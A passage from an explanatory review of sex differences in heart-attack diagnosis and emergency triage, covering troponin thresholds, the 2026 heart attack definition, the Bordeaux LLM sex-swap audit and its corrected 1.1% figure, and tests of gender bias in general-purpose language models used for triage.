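The other explanation is that many of the additional women had little to gain from standard treatment. A stent can't help someone whose heart injury has nothing to do with her arteries, and no randomised trial has shown how to treat such patients. This kind of injury was more common in the women (38%) than in the men (24%), so part of the treatment gap was probably appropriate.

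That can't explain the whole gap in treatment, because the gap remained among patients with a type 1 heart attack. After the switch, 35% of these women and 57% of these men had a stent or bypass surgery. The women were older on average, but the differences in treatment were similar above and below the median age of 73. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may have missed some type 1 heart attacks in women, because fewer women had the angiogram that would have revealed them.

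Women may also benefit less than men from the same procedures. A stent or surgery was associated with about half the odds of a later heart attack or cardiovascular death in men, but in women the odds ratio was 0.90 and compatible with no benefit. Lee and colleagues note that women's heart attacks more often have causes such as a tear in a coronary artery or disease of the smallest vessels. But doctors chose whom to treat, so the comparison may partly reflect which patients were well enough for a procedure. In the same analysis, statins, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors (a type of blood pressure drug) were linked to similar reductions in risk in both sexes. If those results are right, doctors could have helped more women by prescribing these drugs.

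Whichever explanation is right, the trial was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. The older test had already identified 71% of the women in the main comparison, so the switch gave their doctors little new information. If diagnosis and treatment had cut the additional women's risk by a quarter, from 13% to about 10%, the rate for all women with heart injury would have fallen by only about one percentage point. Romiti and colleagues report that the trial also found no significant difference among the newly identified patients alone, but that group was much smaller.

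Both explanations are probably partly true. The trial cannot show how much each contributes, because the researchers randomised the test and left treatment to the doctors' judgment. The lower threshold changed which women were recorded as having heart injury. That could save lives only if doctors then found the cause of each woman's injury and treated it where possible, which the trial did not require.

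A case in Favaro's article shows how much depends on what doctors do after a troponin test. Karen Humphrey, a 47-year-old woman in British Columbia, felt squeezing in her chest and pain down her arm. Doctors told her her troponin was too low for a heart attack, but she insisted on more tests, and an angiogram showed a 90% blockage in one artery. Her pain later returned, and doctors repeatedly sent her home after troponin tests, until she refused to leave and had another heart attack while staff were monitoring her. The article doesn't give her readings, so it's unclear whether a lower threshold would have changed the diagnosis. A badly narrowed artery may not yet have damaged enough heart muscle to raise troponin above any threshold.

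Less testing isn't always a sign of neglect. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) describes 40,979 adults with chest pain at 25 American emergency departments that followed a standard troponin protocol. Women had fewer heart tests than men, but they were also less likely to die or have a heart attack within 30 days, even after adjustment for their first troponin result. Most of these patients had no serious heart problem, whereas the treatment gap in Scotland was among patients with proven heart injury.

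### Weaker results for troponin T

Abbott's test measures troponin I, one of two forms that hospitals use. Studies of the other form, troponin T, have given less support to separate limits. Romiti and colleagues review several of them:

- In a study of 2,734 patients with a suspected heart attack, separate limits changed only three diagnoses. Two women gained a diagnosis of heart attack and one man lost his.
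- In a study of more than 1,200 patients with chest pain, separate limits raised the share of women with a heart attack from 16.6% to 22.6%, but did not improve the prediction of later outcomes.
- A large retrospective study found that separate limits reclassified 8.4% of patients and again predicted risk no better than the single limit. However, women's risk began to rise at 10 to 12 ng/L, below the single limit of 14.

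None of these studies used the separate limits to guide care, so they show only whether the limits predict who will do badly, not whether a diagnosis would have helped.

The weak results have a plausible technical explanation. Early studies put women's limit for troponin T at about 9 or 10 ng/L, only slightly below the single limit of 14, and most people having a heart attack have readings far above both. According to Mills and colleagues, the latest troponin T test can measure lower concentrations in healthy women, and women's limit on it is half of men's. They predict that separate limits will matter about as much for the new test as for troponin I.

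Romiti and colleagues cite a study of troponin I by Cullen and others, which found that separate limits identified more women at high risk but might miss some men. The Scottish results are reassuring, since men below their higher limit had about the same adjusted risk as women below theirs.

Hospitals also use a very low troponin limit to decide who can safely go home, and this limit need not differ by sex. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024) reports that a shared limit of 5 ng/L was safe and effective for this purpose in both sexes. A woman's reading of 10 ng/L falls between that limit and the diagnostic limit of 16 ng/L, so staff would normally repeat the test before deciding.

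### The 2026 definition of a heart attack

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, by Mills and colleagues, makes separate troponin limits for women and men part of the definition of heart injury. The previous version, from 2018, had already recommended them for high-sensitivity tests, but many hospitals kept a single limit. Mills and colleagues argue that separate limits are necessary to avoid a systematic bias against recognising heart injury in women. They base this on how troponin is distributed in healthy people. That is a good reason to correct the limit, but no trial has yet shown that doing so improves women's health.

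The new definition also replaces the numbered types of heart attack with three categories: primary (starting in a coronary artery), secondary (resulting from another acute illness) and procedure-related. A tear in the wall of a coronary artery, a spasm of the artery and a clot that has travelled from elsewhere all now count as primary. The World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026) describes all three of these causes as more common in women.

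Under the 2018 definition, these causes were type 2, the same category as heart attacks brought on by another illness. The change could affect care because the new definition encourages doctors to perform an angiogram and look for the specific cause when they suspect a primary heart attack. Mills and colleagues advise doctors to consider a tear particularly in women who are under 50, are pregnant or have recently given birth.

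Other parts of the definition may reduce the number of women diagnosed with a heart attack. To confirm a secondary (type 2) heart attack, doctors now need images showing either narrowed arteries or new damage to the heart muscle. In Scotland, type 2 heart attacks made up 16% of heart injury in women and 12% in men. Some of these women would now be diagnosed with heart injury but not a heart attack.

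The definition also sets different electrocardiogram limits for women and men. In two of the chest leads, the threshold for ST-segment elevation is 1.5 mm in women, 2 mm in men aged 40 or over, and 2.5 mm in younger men.

A Canadian trial called CODE-MI addresses the question the Scottish trial left open. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin–Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women* (Zhao, Izadnegahdar and colleagues, 2020) describes its stepped-wedge design, which compares a lower limit for women with the usual single limit at 30 hospitals. Both limits are applied to high-sensitivity tests, so an improvement in the test should not confuse the result. The researchers do not appear to have published findings yet, and a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah lists only the design paper.

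Danish researchers are also testing separate limits at 22 sites, listed in FindATrial's *Evaluating sex-specific troponin levels for diagnosing heart attacks*. They will exclude the first month after the new limits take effect, to give staff time to adjust.

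## The Bordeaux audit of recorded triage decisions

Experiments with nurses and doctors keep the patient's symptoms the same, but each one covers only a few invented cases. In 2024 Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues proposed the sex-swap audit to make the same comparison with real patients' records. The idea comes from hiring research, in which investigators send employers the same application under a woman's name and a man's.

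The team has published results three times, with different numbers. The first was a conference paper, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*. *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) then reported a fuller audit, which the team later revised and retitled *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. Other researchers quote the 2.1% figure from the second paper, but that is about double what its data support, and the revised figure is 1.1%.

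### Training a model to triage like a Bordeaux nurse

The researchers randomly split 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021 into two halves of 72,444. They trained the model on one half and kept the other for the test. Each record held the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medical history, and the triage nurse's free-text note.

The model was Mistral NeMo, a medium-sized language model from the French company Mistral. For each record, it output a single number from 2 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). It matched the nurse's level on about two thirds of the test records, while always answering "3" would have matched 41%. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. Two larger models did no better.

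A second model, Mistral Small, then rewrote every test record to switch the patient's sex. In French this means changing pronouns, nouns ("patient" becomes "patiente") and the endings of many adjectives and participles. Two people checked 500 of the rewritten French records for failures, meaning changed or invented clinical information, and found none. The true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.6%.

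Finally, the first model triaged the rewritten record, and the researchers compared the result with its prediction for the original. This step doesn't use the triage level the nurse assigned. Because both predictions come from the same model, its frequent errors don't invalidate the comparison, but they do make it harder to draw conclusions about nurses.

### Which patients the audit leaves out

The researchers excluded nearly 70% of the 464,989 adult visits in the Bordeaux database before the analysis. They discarded incomplete records and visits before 2016, because the hospital had introduced a new triage scale in 2015. They also excluded level 1 patients, because there were few of them and they are so obviously in danger that bias could have little effect on their triage.

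They also removed complaints that only one sex can have, such as some kinds of genital bleeding, and searched the notes and medical histories for 33 words or parts of words related to pregnancy, menstruation, the menopause, the prostate and similar subjects. A sex swap makes no sense for a pregnant patient. But the search also covered past illnesses, so it could exclude a woman with chest pain because she had once had a caesarean or breast cancer. The 28-year-old with the possible ectopic pregnancy, whose triage depends heavily on her being a woman, would not be in this audit.

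The search probably removed some unrelated patients too. It matched strings of letters anywhere in the text, and one of them was "peni", which also occurs in "penicilline" when a nurse leaves out the accent. Another was "ivg", the French abbreviation for abortion, which doctors also use for left-sided heart failure.

The team ran a second test on 76,432 visits to the Boston hospital that Coggan and colleagues had studied. These records are less suitable because their text came from discharge notes, which the triage nurse neither wrote nor saw. The researchers cut the notes down to information available when the patient arrived. But a doctor writes a discharge note at the end of a hospital stay, knowing the diagnosis, and may choose which early symptoms to mention accordingly.

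The Boston patients were also older, with a mean age of 60 against 46 in Bordeaux, and 60% of them had been in triage level 1 or 2. The Boston result is a useful check that the method runs in another language. It is weaker evidence about triage nurses than the French result, because any gap could come from how doctors wrote up women's and men's hospital stays.

### From an 8.4% flip rate to a 1.1% difference

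In Bordeaux the flip rate was 8.4%. The researchers calculated the directional skew, or net shift, separately for each direction of the swap:

| Change made to the record | Records | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Directional skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 40,082 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points towards less urgent |
| Female to male | 32,362 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points towards more urgent |

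Both skews mean that the female version of a record tended to get the less urgent level. (The discussion section of the paper attaches each figure to the opposite swap. Its results table and its counts by triage level agree with the directions given here.)

The two skews come from groups of different sizes, so combining them takes three steps:

1. A skew of 1.3% on 40,082 male records is a net difference of about 521 records.
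2. A skew of 0.8% on 32,362 female records is a net difference of about 259 records.
3. Together that is 780 out of 72,444 records, or about 1.1%.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues give the same figure in their revised version (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.3%). The equivalent calculation for Boston, with skews of 2.0 and 2.5 points, gives 2.2% (interval 1.7% to 2.7%).

### Where "2.1%" came from

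The November 2025 version stated that the female variant of a record was 2.1 percentage points more likely than the male one to get a less urgent level, which is the sum of the two skews (1.3 and 0.8). Its figure for Boston, 4.4 points, is also the sum of the two skews there.

Adding the two skews is a mistake, because each already measures the whole difference between a female and a male version, in a different set of patients. If women are 12 cm shorter than men in one town and 14 cm shorter in another, they are not 26 cm shorter in the two towns combined. The overall difference lies between the two skews.

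That version already contained the correct figure, expressed as a difference in mean triage level. The female version's mean was 0.011 higher, meaning less urgent, which is exactly the difference that a net 1.1% of records moving by one level would produce.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of general-purpose models, still cites the older figure of 2.1% and the November abstract's "over 150,000" admissions. There were actually 144,888 admissions, and the comparison used only half of those records.

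Confusingly, the conference paper's results also come to about 2%, this time without an arithmetical error. According to Inserm, about 5% of women's cases were classified as less critical and 1.81% as more critical, a net difference of 3.2 points. For men, 2.9% were classified as less critical and 3.7% as more critical, a net difference of 0.8 points. The average of the two differences is 2.0 points. The team trained different models for that paper, so the estimate for the same hospital roughly halved between the first publication and the last.

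### Most of the net effect is between levels 2 and 3

The Bordeaux flip rate of 8.4% was more than seven times the net effect. In Boston the flip rate was 28%, nearly thirteen times the net effect. Most changes therefore cancelled out, and many probably had little to do with sex. When a model gives levels 3 and 4 almost equal probability, a trivial change of wording can change its prediction. Researchers could measure how often this happens by rewording the records without changing the patient's sex and counting the predictions that change. Reporting the Bordeaux flip rate as the amount of bias would greatly exaggerate the bias.

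The changes that don't cancel out are concentrated in one place. The November version breaks down the results by triage level, and from those figures it is possible to work out roughly how many pairs of records fell on either side of each boundary. The calculation assumes that every changed record moved by one level:

| Boundary | Female version less urgent | Female version more urgent | Net difference against the female version |
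|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 and 3 | 1,505 | 845 | 660 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1,600 | 1,415 | 185 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 350 | 385 | −35 |
| Total | 3,455 | 2,645 | 810 |

About four fifths of the net difference is between levels 2 and 3, where an error is most likely to matter. The model had originally placed about 13,300 records in level 2, so a net difference of 660 equals one in twenty of them, which is hard to see from the overall figure of 1.1%.

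Guerra-Adames and colleagues drew attention to level 3 instead, and described the effect at the most urgent level as negligible. They compared how often a swap made a record more urgent. That comparison could not show an effect at level 2 in Bordeaux, because they had removed level 1 and no record could move up. An effect does appear in moves to a less urgent level, which occurred in 9.9% of level 2 records when the swap was from male to female and 5.4% when it was from female to male.

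The audit's results partly match the levels that nurses recorded. In the team's earlier analysis of 273,151 visits, women were more likely than men to get level 3 rather than the more urgent level 2, and men had 1.20 times women's odds of getting level 5 rather than level 4. The audit also found women disadvantaged between levels 2 and 3 and slightly favoured between levels 4 and 5. Between levels 3 and 4, however, women were favoured in the recorded levels but not in the audit. Differences between women's and men's complaints may explain the recorded gap there, because only the audit held the written complaint constant.

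### Changing only the note or only the sex field

A patient's sex appears in a Bordeaux record both as a field entry and in the wording of the note. The researchers also changed each separately to see which mattered more, and the results were strange.

Changing only the wording made predictions more urgent by a net 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the change was from male to female or from female to male. Changing only the field made them less urgent by about 4 points, again in both directions. The flip rates rose to 19% and 32%, although both edits were smaller than the full swap.

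If "patiente" makes a prediction less urgent because it marks the patient as a woman, replacing it with "patient" should make the prediction more urgent. The shifts did not reverse in this way, so they must come mainly from something other than the patient's sex. The most likely explanation is that half-changed records are unlike anything in the training data. The model learned from consistent records, and a note about "la patiente" under a field marked male may produce unpredictable results.

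The November version presented the separate tests as a sign that bias works through several channels. That reading is hard to defend because the effect of editing is much larger than any effect of sex. The revised abstract makes the more cautious claim that the difference appears mainly in the full swap.

The full swap does pass the reversal test. The researchers found skews of 1.3 points in one direction and −0.8 in the other, which is what would result if sex accounted for 1.05 points and rewriting pushed every record 0.25 points towards less urgent. Editing seems to cause little distortion when the whole record changes consistently.

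### Did the model learn the gap from the hospital?

Mistral NeMo was trained on a large amount of general text before it saw any hospital records, and it could have picked up stereotypes about women from that text. To check, the team trained a much smaller model from scratch using only text from the Bordeaux emergency department. Its predictions showed a gap in the same direction, about two thirds as large as Mistral NeMo's. This makes it unlikely that the gap comes mostly from general text. The remaining third can't simply be attributed to general text either, because the two models also differ in size and design.

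In another check, the researchers removed the markers of sex from the Boston records and retrained a model on them. The gap between its predictions for women and men disappeared. They conclude that the gap comes from the explicit markers, which might be useful to developers of triage software.

This check adds little to the case that nurses are biased. Removing sex markers stops a model from using them, whatever the reason they had helped it predict the triage levels nurses assigned. The team ran the check only on the Boston data, so it doesn't establish that removing the markers would have the same effect in French, where far more words indicate a patient's gender.

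### The nurse's sex and experience

In the conference paper, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that the gap was larger when the nurse was female or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse was more experienced. In the revised version, the gap again depended on whether the nurse and the patient were of the same sex. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has captured stable features of the records rather than random noise.

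The audit doesn't show that female nurses are more biased. According to Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, female nurses handled 80% of the Bordeaux visits, so a model trained on those visits has about four times as many decisions by female nurses as by male nurses. Female nurses also used the middle of the scale more. After adjustment for the patient's age and sex, male nurses had 1.18 times female nurses' odds of choosing level 4 over level 3. Female and male nurses may also work different shifts and see different patients.

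Research elsewhere suggests the gap may have more to do with how nurses triage men. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Vigil and others in which women got similar triage levels from male and female nurses, while men in severe pain got more urgent levels from female nurses and less urgent ones from male nurses. This pattern would produce both of the conference paper's findings, a larger gap with female nurses and a larger gap at high pain scores, without anyone downgrading women. *Emergency Severity Index scores differ by health providers gender* also reports that female practitioners assigned more urgent levels than male ones, but only to patients under 55.

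The gap was smaller among more experienced nurses, which is harder to explain. Before building the audit, the team interviewed ten triage nurses in Bordeaux and Paris, who said that novices keep closely to the guidelines and experienced nurses rely more on intuition. If the gap came from snap judgments that override the guidelines, it should therefore grow with experience. Perhaps novices follow the written rules but have less to guide them when the rules leave a choice.

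Most of the ten nurses also recognised a stereotype that men are "whiny" about pain. They did not necessarily agree with it, and thought that women and men ended up rating their pain about the same. Ten nurses' accounts of their own work can't rule out an implicit bias against women, but they don't fit easily with the idea that French triage nurses think women exaggerate more than men.

### From a model's predictions to nurses' bias

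The November version claimed much more than its data supported. It described the results as "compelling evidence" that the disparities are embedded in clinical practice, and concluded that the existence of these biases was no longer in question. The revised abstract describes the effects as "small and documentation-level" and the work as a feasibility study that can generate hypotheses. This is much fairer, though the discussion still gives implicit biases and systemic factors as the likely causes.

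The main difficulty is that a model learns to use the patient's sex whenever it helps to predict the recorded level, and it may help for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with chest pain have notes that are identical except for sex. The nurse sees that 55 of the men and 45 of the women look grey and sweaty but doesn't write it down. She puts those patients in level 2 and the rest in level 3, applying the same rule to everybody. A model that has only the notes will be most accurate if it predicts level 2 for every man and level 3 for every woman, so its prediction for every one of these records will change when the researchers swap the sex.

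Guerra-Adames and colleagues present such missing cues mainly as a gap in coverage. In the example, however, the missing cue makes unbiased triage look biased. A missing cue could just as easily hide real bias, if women looked sicker than their notes showed and nurses failed to act on what they saw.

The 1.1% also doesn't measure the systemic factors they mention, though these may well disadvantage women. A triage grid that ranks an ache between the shoulder blades too low will do so for both versions of a record, so comparing the two will show no difference.

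Nobody re-triaged the records either. If experienced nurses had assessed a sample of the flipped pairs without knowing the patient's sex, the researchers would have some idea whether the level for the female version was too low or the level for the male version too high. Later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, would have been another imperfect guide.

The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty. The researchers obtained it by resampling the test records 1,000 times, so it reflects only chance in which patients ended up in the test. They trained the main model once, and a second training run on the same data could give a different gap. The other results from the same hospital suggest that the uncertainty from training is larger than the published interval, since the model built from scratch implies a gap of about 0.7% and the conference paper about 2%.

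All of these estimates and the French experiment with simulated chest pain patients point in the same direction. The audit is therefore decent evidence that, in Bordeaux, recorded triage levels are slightly less urgent for women than for men whose written records look the same. It does not show whether nurses' attitudes are the reason.

### The national projection

The November version estimated about 220,000 additional undertriage assignments a year in France by multiplying 20.9 million annual emergency visits by women's 50% share and by the Bordeaux figure of 2.1%. It used the same 2.1% to estimate 1.63 million for the United States. With the corrected percentage, the French estimate falls to about 110,000.

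The audit did not measure how urgent a level each patient's condition warranted, so this figure is not a count of undertriaged patients, let alone harmed ones. If some of the gap comes from nurses giving men more urgent levels than they need, the women in those pairs were given the right level.

The projection also applies one hospital's result to every emergency department in France, including those that use a different triage scale. It covers patients the researchers had excluded, such as pregnant women and people in level 1. The 1.1% has no meaning for pregnant women because their cases have no male version to compare.

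A net figure also hides much larger differences in each direction. In the Bordeaux test, the female version was rated less urgent in 4.8% of pairs and more urgent in 3.7%. Scaled up in the same way, that would be about 500,000 visits a year in which a woman was rated less urgent than a man with the same record would be, and about 380,000 in which she was rated more urgent. Many of these differences would be between levels 3 and 4 on a quiet morning, when the doctor might see her just as soon, but others would be between levels 2 and 3 on a crowded night, when the rating could change how long she waits.

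## Tests of general-purpose language models on triage

The Bordeaux team trained its model to imitate the hospital's nurses. In most other audits, researchers describe a patient to a general-purpose model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and ask for a triage level. The model has not been trained on one hospital's decisions, so its answer reflects associations from its general training text and any later tuning by its developer. If it rates a woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man, that is evidence about the model and not about nurses in any hospital.

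Such gaps matter because hospitals are trying out these models as triage aids and people at home ask chatbots whether they need to go to an emergency department.

### Five models and 9,346 pairs

The most detailed test of changing the patient's sex is EQUITRIAGE, which Young and Matthews published in May 2026. They took 9,368 records from the Boston database that Coggan and colleagues had used and reduced each to a few lines giving a first name, age, gender, complaint, vital signs, pain score and medication. The records are anonymous, so they invented first names to match each patient's gender and race.

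The researchers then copied 9,346 of the records with the gender and name switched. The other 22 had complaints that only one sex can have. For example, "Keisha, 59-year-old female", with abdominal pain and a breathing rate of 46, became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" with the same readings. Five models triaged all 18,714 originals and copies under four sets of instructions.

These are the results for the plainest instruction. The percentages for each direction and the directional skew follow from the published flip rates and ratios:

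| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Ratio (95% interval) | Directional skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 points against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 points against women |
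| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.5 points against men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 1.8 points against men |

Two models clearly skew against women, two are close to even, and Nemotron skews slightly against men. Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 is closer to even than Gemini's 1.34, but its answers change so often that its skew in percentage points is about as large as Gemini's.

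Young and Matthews describe the bias they found as substantially larger than the Bordeaux figure of 2.1%, but they are comparing ratios with a percentage. Expressed as a ratio, the Bordeaux result is about 1.3, which is similar to Gemini's, and only DeepSeek's ratio is clearly larger. Level 1 patients also made up 16.8% of the sample, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's patients, so none of these percentages can be used to predict what would happen in a real department.

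### How often a model changes its answer to the same question

A flip means little if the model would have changed its answer on a repeat of the same record. Young and Matthews gave Gemini the same 500 records twice, with identical wording, and two of the 499 usable pairs got different levels. This noise floor of 0.4% is far below Gemini's flip rate of 11.7%. They did not repeat the check on the other four models. They had decided in advance to treat anything under 5% as noise.

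Their own data suggest that 5% was too low for three of the models. In one of the four conditions, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from every record. Once those are gone, Keisha's record and DeShawn's are the same text, so any difference between the two answers has to be noise:

| Model | Flip rate with the sex swapped | Flip rate with identical blinded text | Agreement with nurses, full text | Agreement with nurses, blinded text |
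|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.44 | 0.21 |

(Agreement is weighted kappa, the measure on which the Bordeaux model scored 0.72.)

DeepSeek changed its answer about as often when the same text was repeated as when the patient's sex was swapped. Nemotron changed its answer more often on identical text than on swapped text, perhaps because it had less information on which to base an answer. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation. The flip rates support that conclusion only for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, and there is no good evidence of it for Mistral.

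The direction of the flips is stronger evidence, because random changes should affect the female and male versions equally often. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.00 on identical text, as expected, so its 2.15 on swapped text reflects a systematic difference in how it treats the two versions, even though its flip rate is no higher than its noise.

### Where the tilt is largest

The gap was especially large for chest pain in both models that disadvantage women. DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the male version in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was 4.8. The researchers had expected a similar gap for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios there were only 1.45 and 1.20.

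Men with chest pain are also at higher average risk than women, as the Western Australian records showed. A model that had learned this from medical writing would lean in the same direction as one that had learned a stereotype.

Gemini's ratio rose with the patient's age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those 65 and over. GPT-4.1-Nano showed the same trend, while DeepSeek's ratio peaked in middle age. Young and Matthews contrast this with research on heart attacks in which women's excess of deaths over men was largest among younger patients. But that research measured deaths in hospital, not triage levels, so the contrast does not show that the models reverse a known human bias.

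The researchers also tried to separate the effects of name and gender. When they changed only the gender word in DeepSeek's prompts, the ratio was 1.57. When they replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, it was 1.02. DeepSeek therefore responds to the stated gender. Changing both name and gender may have produced a larger ratio because a matching name strengthens the gender signal, or because a mismatch such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male" weakens it.

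For Gemini the ratios were 1.00 when only the gender word changed and 0.82 when only the name changed, and the researchers infer that its bias appears only when the two combine. This inference is doubtful because they ran the original records through one online service and these altered ones through another. Each of these alterations, even the change from one woman's name to another's, changed 18% to 19% of Gemini's answers, more than the full swap did. The change of service probably caused many of those differences. DeepSeek ran on one service throughout.

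### Hiding the patient's name, age and gender

A model that isn't given the patient's sex can't treat two otherwise identical records differently because of it. Blinding is therefore certain to remove the directional gap in a swap test, apart from noise, so the more useful result is how much agreement with the nurses each model loses. Gemini lost almost none, DeepSeek lost more, and Nemotron lost about half, though some of this loss is due to the missing age, which matters a great deal in triage.

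Young and Matthews tried a version that removed the name and gender but kept the age. They report that DeepSeek still had a ratio of 1.25, and conclude that age carries part of its gender bias. That doesn't follow, because the woman's and man's versions are again identical, even with the age kept. The 1.25 comes from comparing each blinded record with the labelled original, so it more likely reflects the effect of the removed labels.

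The test also leaves out the patients for whom blinding would be most dangerous. If the record of the 28-year-old with the possible ectopic pregnancy listed only "abdominal pain", software without her age and sex would have no basis to flag pregnancy.

In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), Lee, Shang and colleagues called removing sex and race a reasonable approach in triage. They changed their position in the journal version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), where they write that masking is not a simple fix because sex and race sometimes carry clinical information.

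Blinding also leaves indirect cues in place. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* added sentences about characteristics such as insurance, missed appointments or earlier emergency visits to 220 Boston records, one at a time, and asked GPT-4o mini for a triage level. Each of the 32 characteristics had a favourable and an unfavourable sentence, and for about three quarters of them the two sentences led to different average levels. For some, both sentences moved the level in the same direction, so mentioning the subject may have mattered more than what the sentence said about it.

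Some of those sentences may justify changing a triage level, since a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, or who is afraid of a partner, may well need more urgent attention. The study did not test sex either, but it does show what blinding can miss. If a model lowers the urgency rating of anyone with a history of anxiety, and more women than men have one on file, women's ratings will fall more than men's on average, even when their sex is hidden.

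*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used a similar method to test ten open models on children's triage, varying cues such as how the child arrived and how crowded the department was. Larger models and those with medical training were not reliably less biased. A small model that the researchers had trained further for the task was the least sensitive to the cues in most analyses.

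### Telling a model to be fair, or to think aloud

Young and Matthews also tried telling the models to ignore age, gender, race and name. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing agreement, but DeepSeek's barely changed. GPT-4.1-Nano became much worse, with its flip rate rising from 9.9% to 38.1%. It also now tilted against men by about 4 points, nearly as much as DeepSeek tilts against women. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. The longer prompt may also have made its answers less stable in general, which only a repeat run with the same prompt could show.

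Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the nurses. Flip rates rose to 47–64% in every model except Gemini, which put 93% of patients in level 1 and so had little room to flip. DeepSeek's skew against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because it now changed its answer in 57.5% of pairs.

Young and Matthews explain the loss of accuracy as a cascade in which a model that has to list the patient's risk factors treats each one as a reason for more urgency, until almost everyone looks critical. This is plausible, and longer answers also give random differences more chances to build up.

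Gemini's collapse is so extreme that it may be partly a technical fault. With the plain instruction, it put only 1.6% of patients in level 1. The researchers capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, and do not describe checking whether this cut off long answers before their conclusion.

Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced bias. They compared average levels, so random flips in opposite directions would have cancelled out, which may explain some of the disagreement. Reasoning removed the difference between women and men in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, and shrank it in Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering without a special prompt, showed no significant effect of sex or race.

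### Accuracy measured against the nurses

In both studies, "accuracy" on the Boston records means agreement with the level a nurse assigned. If nurses there gave some women too low a priority, a model that assigned those women the right level would score worse than one that copied the error. This is a real possibility, given the gap that Coggan and colleagues found at this hospital. The flip rates and ratios avoid the problem because they compare each model only with itself.

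Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by also using Korean records for which experts had later agreed on the correct triage level. When they asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its agreement fell from 0.56 to 0.49 on the Boston records, but only from 0.60 to 0.57 on the Korean ones. With detailed guidelines for the reasoning, it fell to 0.39 on the Boston records and stayed at 0.60 on the Korean ones. Some of the apparent worsening in Boston may therefore be a departure from the nurses' habits.

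Young and Matthews also checked calibration against hospital admission, which does not depend on the nurses' levels. At each level DeepSeek assigned, the shares of women and men admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that a model can pass this check and still fail a sex-swap test. That is true in principle, but this check may have been too easy to pass. If it included the swapped copies, as their description suggests, the groups labelled women and men were largely the same patients, with the same admission outcomes.

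### The same headache at 25 and at 65

A much smaller test produced a much larger gap. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, wrote a single message from a patient who has had a constant headache for two weeks. Painkillers don't help, the patient's vision is getting blurry, most mornings bring nausea, and there are sometimes spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong varied only the stated age and sex, and sent each version to three models 30 times. The table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency department:

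| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

All three models sent 25-year-old men to an emergency department far more often than 25-year-old women. At 65 there was no difference between the sexes. When the models did not send young women to an emergency department, they nearly always recommended a doctor's appointment, although they rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone.

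Wong's explanation is that the models tend to give women a different diagnosis, idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure in the skull without a tumour or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men, mostly affects women of childbearing age, and is usually managed in outpatient clinics. Each answer had to state a diagnosis and an action. A language model writes its answer in order, so once it has written "IIH", the advice that follows tends to fit IIH. For a man, the model is more likely to mention a tumour and recommend an urgent scan.

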